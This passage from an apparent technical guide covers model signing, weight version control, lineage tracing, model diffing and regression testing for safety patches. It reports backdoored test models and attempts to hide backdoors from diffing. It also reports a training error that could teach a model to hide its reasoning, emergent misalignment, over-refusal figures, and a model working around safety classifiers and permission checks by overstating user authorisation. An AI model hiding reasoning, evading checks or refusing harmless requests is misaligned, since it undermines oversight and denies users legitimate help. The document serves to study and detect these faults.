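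A developer can also sign statements about a model, known as attestations. CoSAI divides them into three kinds:

- **Integrity claims** give the model's hash.
- **Provenance claims** give the process and the inputs that produced the model.
- **Property claims** give facts about the model, such as its score on a test.

For the medication-dose patch, a provenance claim would list the base model's root hash, the pharmacists' data and the training code. The team that ran the 500 test questions could sign a property claim containing the result. The signature would let anyone check who made the claim, but it wouldn't guarantee that the claim is true.

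OMS does not yet handle long chains of such claims well. In July 2026, Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI and works on security at OpenAI, said the format still allowed only one claim per file, so a model with a long history could need tens of files. Version 1.1, from October 2025, had added support for hardware security keys, and version 1.2 was close to release. Version 2 was meant to combine the separate files. One proposal would put each signed claim on its own line of a single document, but then somebody could delete a line, such as one recording a bad test result. The group had not settled on a solution.

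Some model hubs, the sites where developers share models, already use OMS. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle's upload software generates signatures automatically. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, which would protect people who never check signatures themselves.

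### Early version control for weights

Git, the most widely used version-control program, works well for source code but poorly for files of many gigabytes. An extension called Git LFS stores large files elsewhere and leaves a small pointer in their place. Git LFS saves a complete new copy of a file after any change, however small.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Git-Theta*, built an extension that looks inside the model file. It treats each weight matrix or similar block of numbers as a separate parameter group and checks which groups have changed. For a changed group, it stores the smallest adequate description:

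- all the new values, after full retraining
- the positions and values of the changed numbers, if there are only a few (a sparse update)
- the two thin matrices, if the change is an adapter (a low-rank update).

To load a version, Git-Theta works back through the history and reapplies the stored changes.

Kandpal and colleagues compared it with Git LFS over six successive versions of T0 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights.

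| Change | Git LFS | Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Add the original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB |
| Train an adapter | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Retrain all weights on one task | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Retrain all weights on another task | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Average the two retrained models | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Remove unused tokens | 11.4 GB | Almost nothing |

Git-Theta used 41.5 GB in total. Kandpal and colleagues report 57.0 GB for Git LFS, which would make the saving 27%, but six copies of 11.4 GB come to 68.4 GB, which makes it 39%. The large savings came from small changes such as the adapter, which took 98% less space to store. The modest savings on full retraining came from ordinary file compression. Git-Theta was slower, taking nearly eight minutes to save the adapter version, compared with less than two and a half for Git LFS.

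Git-Theta's diff lists added, removed and modified parameter groups. For the medication-dose patch, it would list the 64 adapted matrices. A reviewer could use that list to confirm that nothing else changed, but not to learn anything about doses. When two people have changed the same group, Git-Theta lets the user keep either change, discard both, or average them. Averaging is risky for safety patches because it undid the toxicity patch in Arif and colleagues' tests.

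Kandpal and colleagues also found exact hashes too strict. Reapplying stored changes on another machine can alter the last digits of a model's weights, which changes an ordinary hash even though nobody has edited the model. They instead used a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives nearly identical weights the same value. This is a sensible way to decide whether to store a new copy, but it is unsuitable for signing, where even a tiny unexplained change should fail the check.

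*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) manages families of models. It stores a derived model as its differences from its parent, a method called delta compression. Across five collections of models, it reduced storage by a factor of 2.1 to 7.0.

Most of that saving comes from rounding the differences before compressing them. When Hao and colleagues only removed exact duplicates, four of the five collections shrank by 5% or less. The exception was a set of models they had trained to share nearly all their weights. MGit rejects a compressed model if its accuracy falls too far, and in the collection with the sevenfold saving no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.11 points. But the restored weights differ from the ones the developer tested, so they would fail a signature check. An accuracy test could also miss a change in some rare unsafe behaviour. A safety team should therefore store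 its released versions exactly. With adapters this takes little extra space, since the medication-dose patch is 17 megabytes and the base model is about 16 gigabytes.

### What registries offer now

The registries available in 2025 and 2026 focus on the records around a model. MLflow's *Model Registry*, part of a widely used open-source toolkit, links each model to the training run that produced it and provides version numbers, aliases, tags and notes. Earlier versions of MLflow organised everything around training runs, but MLflow 3 gives each model or checkpoint its own record. This suits patches, because one training run can produce several candidate adapters.

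Registries now also hold more than model weights. In Databricks' *Prompt Registry reference*, a developer saves a prompt with a message explaining the change, receives a version number and points a "production" alias at that version. The developer can also link the prompt to its evaluation results. A newer MLflow release adds an experimental registry for agent skills, which are reusable instructions for AI agents. Users can choose a fixed version of a skill or follow an alias.

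Access also matters because someone who copies a safety adapter may be able to reverse it, as Han and Takahashi warned. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a hosted version of MLflow's registry with central access control and auditing. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) publishes ModelPack, a vendor-neutral standard for packaging models so they can be moved between systems, which had reached only version 0.0.7 in July 2025.

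A company could build the registry entry shown above with these tools. It would still have to decide to record the chat template, the tuning options and the hardware, and to link them all to one root hash.

### Tracing an inherited fault

Lineage is the record of what each version came from. Suppose the invented company finds in December that its September base model sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. By then it has built a dozen versions on that base, including the medication-dose patch, and it needs to know which have the same fault.

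The team starts with the September snapshot and finds every version that lists it as a parent. It then finds the children of those versions, and continues until none are left. Any version on the resulting list may have the confusion. The pharmacists' corrections may have removed it from the patched version, and training for some other purpose may have made it worse in others, so the team has to run the same test on every model in the list.

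MGit automates this. It stores the models' family tree as a lineage graph, with lines connecting each parent model to its children. A developer can attach a test to all models of one type and run it across the tree. To find which version in a chain introduced a fault, MGit can test the middle version, rule out half the chain and repeat. On Hao and colleagues' short chains, this was at best 1.5 times faster than testing the versions in order.

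MGit can also store the procedure that made each model. When a parent model changes, MGit reruns those procedures to produce new child models and keeps the old ones. This is safer than moving an old patch to a new base, since Li and colleagues found that an adapter trained only on the original model did almost nothing on a damaged version. In Hao and colleagues' user study, 20 practitioners updated models three times faster on average with MGit. The experiments used image models and small language models, so rerunning every procedure would take far more computation for a modern chat model.

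There is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) created jailbreak prompts on several open models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked much better on fine-tuned versions of the model they were created on than on those of unrelated models.

A family tree of weights can miss faults that spread through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company traced much of this to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers containing those words more highly. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then appeared in answers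 without that personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. An unsafe habit could spread in the same way, from one model's answers into another model's training data.

Models can also share a fault because the same process trained them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error in the training of Claude Mythos that exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning) to the function that scores answers during training. A model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to hide what it is doing. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. To find every model with a fault like this, a company has to link each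 version to its training code and reward signals as well as to its data and parent weights.

Tracing is much harder for models that anyone can download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading hub, and finds large family trees of fine-tuned models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads there go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original, so a search has to follow the whole chain. MGit can infer missing parents by comparing weights, and it placed 22 of 23 downloaded models correctly, but it can't detect that one model was trained on another's outputs.

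OpenSSF wants to make such searches automatic. If every dataset and model had a signed provenance record, a tool called GUAC could list all the models trained on a faulty dataset. Maruseac described this in July 2026 as an ideal that might be a few years away.

### What frontier developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their internal registries. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI could compare reward signals across many datasets and search a particular model's fine-tuning data, so it keeps those records in a usable form. Anthropic tracks at least some variants separately from its main models, since it has published a risk report with separate alignment assessments for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

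Their public documents do not show how many internal variants exist, whether the companies sign them, or whether staff can link a single answer to the exact weights, prompts, filters and hardware used to produce it. An outsider who reports an unsafe answer can give the model's public name and the time, but has to rely on the company to work out the rest.

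## Comparing the patched model with the one it replaces

The registry entry for the medication-dose patch lists every file that changed, but not how the patched model's answers differ from the September version's. The team's tests for unsafe doses can only catch problems that someone thought of in advance. To look for other problems, the team can use model diffing, a family of methods that search for differences between two models without anyone specifying what to look for. These methods can compare the models' weights, their answers, or the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer.

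### What a weight diff shows

The simplest comparison subtracts each old matrix from the new one. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for Earth observation, describes the result with three measures: how large the change is, whether the matrix's main directions survive it, and how many directions the change uses. The size of the change is

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

Here W is the old matrix, ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If ρ is 0.01, the change is a hundredth the size of the old matrix.

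For the medication-dose patch, a reviewer could calculate ρ for every matrix and see which layers changed most. The number of directions is less informative here, because the team capped it at 16 when it chose the adapter's rank.

None of these numbers predicts what the model will do. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters and saw a large effect. A large change can also leave the model's behavior the same. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with the matrices that read and write them, would produce a weight diff that is large in every direction, but the model would still compute the same function.

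A more detailed analysis splits the change into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the model's internal activity, the matching u is what the change adds when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so a reviewer can focus on the first few.

To find out what the directions meant, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, ran a million chat transcripts through three open models and looked at the transcripts that matched each direction most strongly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emojis, compared with two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. Qwen also used emojis most often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% of answers and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions was a poor guide to how often a model used emojis. The method also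 can't find a behaviour that never appears in the transcripts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the directions into words, so they didn't need transcripts. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a particular trigger. One version mentioned whales in its answers whenever the prompt contained a code. The best weight-based method ranked about 72,600 words, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was in the top ten. For the whale model, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for".

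Such a list shows a topic but not how the model responds to it. One of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, but paired every prompt with a refusal. When they trained both models with adapters, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. A reviewer of the medication-dose patch might see "dose" and "pharmacist" near the top whether the training had made the advice safer or more dangerous.

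### Comparing the answers

A reviewer can learn more about behaviour by comparing what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the answers, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. It has five steps:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts and collect one answer from each. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
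2. Ask another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to list the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
3. Group similar differences. The software first removes the model names, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" land in the same group.
4. Have Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". The majority in the group decides which model the hypothesis names, and the software drops the group if the majority is below 65%.
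5. Test each hypothesis, first on the original answers and then on answers to 500 new prompts.

In the last step, a language model judges which of the two answers shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. Its input presents the answers in random order and doesn't include which model the hypothesis names. The 500 new prompts matter because a pattern found in the first 1,000 may be a coincidence.

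Kempf and colleagues score each hypothesis in two ways:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either model / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the expected model / prompts where the judge picks either model

A single combined score would hide the difference between how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the new model. Suppose one behaviour appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the new model correctly, while another appears on every prompt but is correct only 55% of the time. If a reviewer subtracts the incorrect identifications from the correct ones and divides by the number of prompts, both behaviours score 0.1, even though the rare one could be a serious fault and the common one is barely distinguishable from chance.

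#### What the comparison found and missed

Kempf and colleagues first tested a Qwen model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The method found that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency. Over 500 prompts, the judge therefore detected the behaviour 17 times and chose the fine-tuned model every time. That is enough to establish the direction of the difference, but the true accuracy could be anything above about 80%.

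The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. This difference had a frequency of 82.6%, so a report sorted by frequency would put it far above the dangerous advice. Automated ratings of how interesting each difference was would not have solved the problem, because the harmful-advice hypothesis scored 2.67 out of 5 while another description of much the same behaviour scored 4.33.

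That other description came from a competing method, which passes both models' answers through a third model and analyses the third model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the method looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. The two methods had similar accuracy overall, but the one using the sparse autoencoder tended to pick up small details of wording and punctuation.

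Kempf and colleagues then ran a test closer to a real update, comparing the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The researchers confirmed these figures by checking the text directly, without the judge.

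However, the hypotheses were much less reliable than in the tests on deliberately altered models. Those from the language-model method were 63.4% accurate on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. A safety patch is also likely to cause subtle changes, so a reviewer should expect many weak hypotheses. The reviewer can measure the noise by comparing two sets of answers from the old model, since any difference the method reports between them must be spurious.

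Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. They detected shorter answers, repetition and factual errors, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself, even though the model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding. The choice of prompts was the problem, since only 57 of the 1,000 were well suited to revealing the assumption. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, it appeared in fewer than 7% of answers and no more often than in the original model. The judges were also inconsistent. One treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

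For the medication-dose patch, the team should therefore add several hundred medication questions to the ordinary prompts. It should include questions on related subjects, such as vitamins, pets' medicines and cooking measurements, because the training may have changed those answers too. The team will still miss some rare faults. If the patch causes a fault in one ordinary answer in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the fault will not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, and a single example would be too few to form a group.

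### Reading activity on unrelated text

A provider has access to the model's internal activity, which can reveal a change before it shows up in answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the old and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training. At the middle layer they calculated, for each of the five positions:

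δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

Here h is the vector that the middle layer produces for the token at that position. If the training had no effect on unrelated text, δ would be close to zero.

The researchers used two methods to interpret δ. They inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to name what the vector represents, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

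The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, and others had been trained to give harmful advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results, could give five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its original, and had to identify what the training was about. It identified the broad subject or aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

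The agent needed only 2 points out of 5 to succeed. For the models with false facts, naming the topic was enough. The agent earned at least 4 points, which required specific details, for only 30% of the models.

The traces also depended on how the researchers prepared the training data. Minder and colleagues argue that the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can do better in training by constantly representing the topic of cakes. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 points in any setting. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left few traces or none.

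### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker traces in the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, known as logits. Training can raise a token's score without making it likely enough to appear in an answer. For each token t and context x, they calculate:

Δ(t, x) = score from the new model − score from the old model

With the recommended settings, both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the software records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks all the tokens by how often they were recorded. The two models must use the same tokenizer, as a patched model and its parent normally do.

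Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture of training data and unrelated text, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. Its lead may be smaller against the best version of the activation method, because Kocher and colleagues read the vectors in a way that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their special prompt.

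A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 habits and to conceal them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the habits. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and the model had learned a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth because of a habit involving one feature of that language. Kocher and colleagues could make these matches because they had the list of 52 habits. A reviewer who saw only "Kotlin" would know to check how the model handles that language, but would still have to work out what was wrong.

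The results of Diff Mining also depended on the text used. Running it on web text did not reveal a habit of using colour words in Spanish answers, but running it on multilingual text put "color" at the top of the list. For the medication-dose patch, the team could run Diff Mining on web pages, medical leaflets and ordinary chats, then compare the three lists.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models, so that combinations of a few features can reconstruct the activity of both. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activity may correspond to something the other model lacks. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activity reduces the total error more.

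Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and sharing the rest. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them present in only one model, their version found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders but usually produced more false positives.

They then compared real models from different developers, using 100 million pairs of matched tokens for each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they found a feature that controls copyright refusals, which they had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

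Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in a Qwen model in all five runs, but several narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find leads, which other tests must then confirm.

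Crosscoders are currently a poor fit for safety patches. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, as a patched model is of its parent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), one cause of false alarms is that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods can't tell a rotated old feature from a new one. The survey also describes a simpler method for models with the same structure, in which a sparse autoencoder is trained on the old model only and then used to measure how strongly each of its features is active in both models. This would show changes in existing features but could miss an entirely new one.

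### From test models to real patches

Like the test models, the medication-dose patch is trained only on examples about a single subject. But it has only 2,400 examples, while the models that learned false facts had 40,000 documents each. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents weakened the traces. A careful team would probably also mix in ordinary conversations to protect the model's other abilities, which would weaken the traces further.

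Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide their models' backdoors by retraining the models with a penalty for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. For the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 8,582nd in Diff Mining's list and from 131st to 13,983rd in the standard activation method's list. The best weight-based method still ranked a whale word first, but an attacker can defeat weight-based methods in other ways, such as by reordering the hidden units. A safety team might use a similar penalty to keep a patch from affecting unrelated answers, and it could remove the same evidence. Finding nothing with these methods is therefore weak evidence that a patch has no side effects.

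A bigger limitation is that most of these experiments measure whether a method can discover what the training was about, which the reviewer of a safety patch already knows. The reviewer needs to find out what else changed. Kempf and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, since their method found two unintended changes, shorter answers and more factual errors. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining often showed higher scores for pornographic words when the training data was mixed with ordinary web text. A team that adds web text to protect a model's general abilities would want to know this, even if the words never appeared in an answer.

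Control models like those Petrowitsch and colleagues used could help narrow down the cause of a side effect. The medication-dose team could train a second adapter on the same 2,400 questions, but with the old model's own answers instead of the pharmacists' corrections. If both adapters make the model's answers shorter, the training process is probably responsible. If only the patch does, the corrections are the more likely cause. Training a second 17-megabyte adapter would take little compute.

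### The diff report

A reviewer cannot work from thousands of answers or a list of 100 words, so the team should turn them into a short report that ranks the differences by potential harm and shows frequency and accuracy beside each one. The example below is invented. It covers 250 medication questions and 500 ordinary prompts, none of which the team used to generate the hypotheses.

| What the patched model does more often | Prompts where the judge saw it | Cases pointing to the patched model | Mark |
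|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to explain label instructions such as "twice daily" | 10 of 250 medication questions | 9 of 10 | Unexplained |
| Tells users to see a pharmacist in answers about cooking or exercise | 15 of 500 ordinary prompts | 14 of 15 | Unexplained |
| Asks for age, weight and other medicines before giving a dose | 100 of 250 medication questions | 97 of 100 | Intended |
| Uses numbered lists | 60 of 500 ordinary prompts | 48 of 60 | Harmless |

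A difference is "intended" if it was requested in the change record. It is "harmless" if someone has examined it and written down why it doesn't matter. The team should not mark a difference "harmless" just because it looks stylistic. Shorter answers may be welcome in a chat about films, but a shorter answer about medicines could leave out a warning. Every other difference stays "unexplained" until someone finds its cause or decides that the patch can't be released with it.

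Each row needs several pairs of answers so the reviewer can check the judge's work. For the first row, one pair might answer a parent who asks what "twice daily" means on a bottle of antibiotics. The old model's answer is to give a dose about every 12 hours, and the patched model's answer is only to ask a pharmacist. The team should pick the pairs at random from the cases the judge counted, because hand-picked examples can make a weak pattern look convincing. It should also include the cases that went against the pattern, such as the one in ten in the first row.

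The report should give both versions' root hashes, the prompts, the sampling settings and the judge's version so that another team can repeat the comparison. Words from Diff Mining or from the weights belong in a separate list of leads until someone tests them with prompts. If "veterinary" ranked high, for example, the team would ask both models about medicines for dogs and cats. The team then moves any confirmed difference into the main table and turns it into a permanent test, which can show whether the patch has caused negative flips, meaning answers that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

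## Regression testing a patch

A regression test checks whether something that worked before a change still works after it. The diff report covers one pair of versions, so the medication-dose team also needs a suite, a fixed collection of tests it can run on every candidate patch. The suite has to show that the patch fixes the unsafe doses and that nothing else broke. The second requirement takes far more questions.

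### Building the suite

The team starts with the question that exposed the fault and adds the kinds of request that a patch is most likely to disturb.

| Part of the suite | Example for the medication-dose patch | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failure | The question that drew an unsafe dose | A patch that doesn't work |
| Paraphrases | The same question with a typo, or with the child's weight in pounds | A patch that works for only one wording |
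| Near-miss harmless requests | What "twice daily" means on a label | Over-refusal |
| Other safety areas | Self-harm, fraud, weapons | Weaker safeguards, broad misbehaviour |
| General ability | Mathematics, coding, factual questions | Forgetting |
| Long conversations | A parent who asks for the dose again after ten messages | A fix that wears off |
| Tool use | A request to look up a medicine's leaflet | Wrong or missing actions |
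| Other languages | The same questions in Hindi or Arabic | Faults that appear in one language only |

Paraphrases matter because a model can handle one wording well and another badly. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts in a baseline framing and four others. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in the baseline framing and 86.7% in one of the others.

In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) use a tool that automatically makes small changes to test inputs and checks whether the answer changes or stays the same as it should, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, adding an extra space should not change the answer. In one test, retraining raised a text classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share that also passed with extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. These were small classifiers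 and the first version was weak, so the results are limited evidence about chat models. But the method suits dosage questions. If a parent gives a child's weight as 44 pounds instead of 20 kilograms, the recommended dose should stay the same.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how over-refusal can rise when a provider adds safety instructions. Anthropic tested four models through its API without a system prompt, then with the system prompt of its Claude.ai app, which includes such instructions. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Each cell gives the result without the prompt, then with it.

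| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

With the prompt, all four models handled harmful requests better and refused more harmless ones. Other parts of the prompt may have contributed to the change.

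Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so users may meet more refusals than the table suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic may mean to block some of those questions, but it also considered its filters too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A provider should therefore test the whole serving stack as well as the model alone.

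Regression tests should cover near-miss requests, which are harmless but concern safety-related subjects, separately from ordinary traffic, because a test on ordinary traffic alone can miss a model's tendency to refuse them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, Beam, that complied with such requests less often than other models did. On 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, however, Beam refused only 2.3%, compared with 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

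*C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits a model's weights to make it refuse chosen categories of request. It limits over-refusal by counting a result as fit for deployment only if the model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests. Competing methods sometimes refused a larger share of harmful requests but exceeded that limit. A 10% ceiling would be too loose for the medication-dose patch, because a model that refused 3% of harmless questions before the patch could refuse 9% after it and still pass.

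### Misbehaviour in other areas

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentioned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had been narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sport to induce emergent misalignment. Each model was asked 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sport model 27.3%.

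The effect does not appear everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. It also describes fixes that reduced misalignment, though some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment varied from question to question, so a test suite with only a few questions could easily miss it.

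*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test called EMERGE, with 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trained model, the test leaves out prompts on the subject of the training, so a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it.

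Across 8 models and 13 training datasets, models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways. A team that tracks only the overall rate could see no change while deception rises and toxic language falls.

The control models in this study resemble a patched model more closely than the misaligned ones do. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. That is encouraging for a patch built on correct answers. Errors in its data are a bigger concern for the medication-dose team, because any wrong advice among its 2,400 training answers would resemble the data that causes emergent misalignment.

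EMERGE also shows why a suite has to report refusals separately. It counts a refusal as a good outcome for dangerous content, so a patch that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score on that measure. It excludes refusals from the score for questions with a reference answer, so a model could raise that score by refusing the hard ones.

An update can also weaken existing safeguards without causing broad misalignment. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5. In one case it declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. A test that checked only for an opening refusal would have passed all such answers. Anthropic grades them strictly, and many of the flagged ones discouraged drug use.

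### Conversations, tools and languages

A model that does well on single questions may do worse in a long conversation. In Anthropic's child-safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of harmful single requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests use different scenarios and grading, so length may not explain the whole gap. Across several subjects, though, reviewers saw the model relax a limit it had already set. The medication-dose suite should therefore include conversations in which a parent pushes back when the model asks for a child's weight.

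Tests of tool use have to check what the model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, so a suite of a few hundred tasks would probably miss it. More common faults are easier to test for. For example, if the medication-dose model normally looks up a leaflet before it answers, the team can check that the patched version still does.

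Results for each language should also stay separate. If a suite has equal numbers of prompts in seven languages and a patch raises the refusal rate by 7 percentage points only in Hindi, the combined rate would rise by just 1 point.

### Forgetting and negative flips

Arif and colleagues' prefixes caused losses in general knowledge and in the effect of earlier patches. These losses are similar to forgetting, in which a model loses an ability through later training. The regression suite should test for both.

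Average scores can hide losses, so the team also needs to count negative flips. The negative flip rate is

negative flip rate = negative flips / questions the old version got right

Accuracy depends on gains as well as losses:

change in accuracy = (newly right answers − newly wrong answers) / all questions

If an update fixes 60 answers and breaks 40, accuracy rises, but users who relied on the 40 previously correct answers may now get wrong ones.

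In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured flips in five main pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on six benchmarks. The table covers three of the benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and MATH (harder mathematics). Each cell gives the negative flip rate and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in points.

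| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) |
| Llama-3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |

Mistral's accuracy on MATH rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

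Some of these flips probably reflect luck more than lost ability. On MMLU-Pro, the old versions got only about 28% to 42% of the questions right when answering without written reasoning. A model that guesses will sometimes be right by chance, and its successor may guess differently. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 had solved about 90% of the problems, Qwen3 lost only 2.6% of them. Sheng and Lu also compared complete new releases, so a small adapter may cause far fewer flips.

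### Predicting which answers will break
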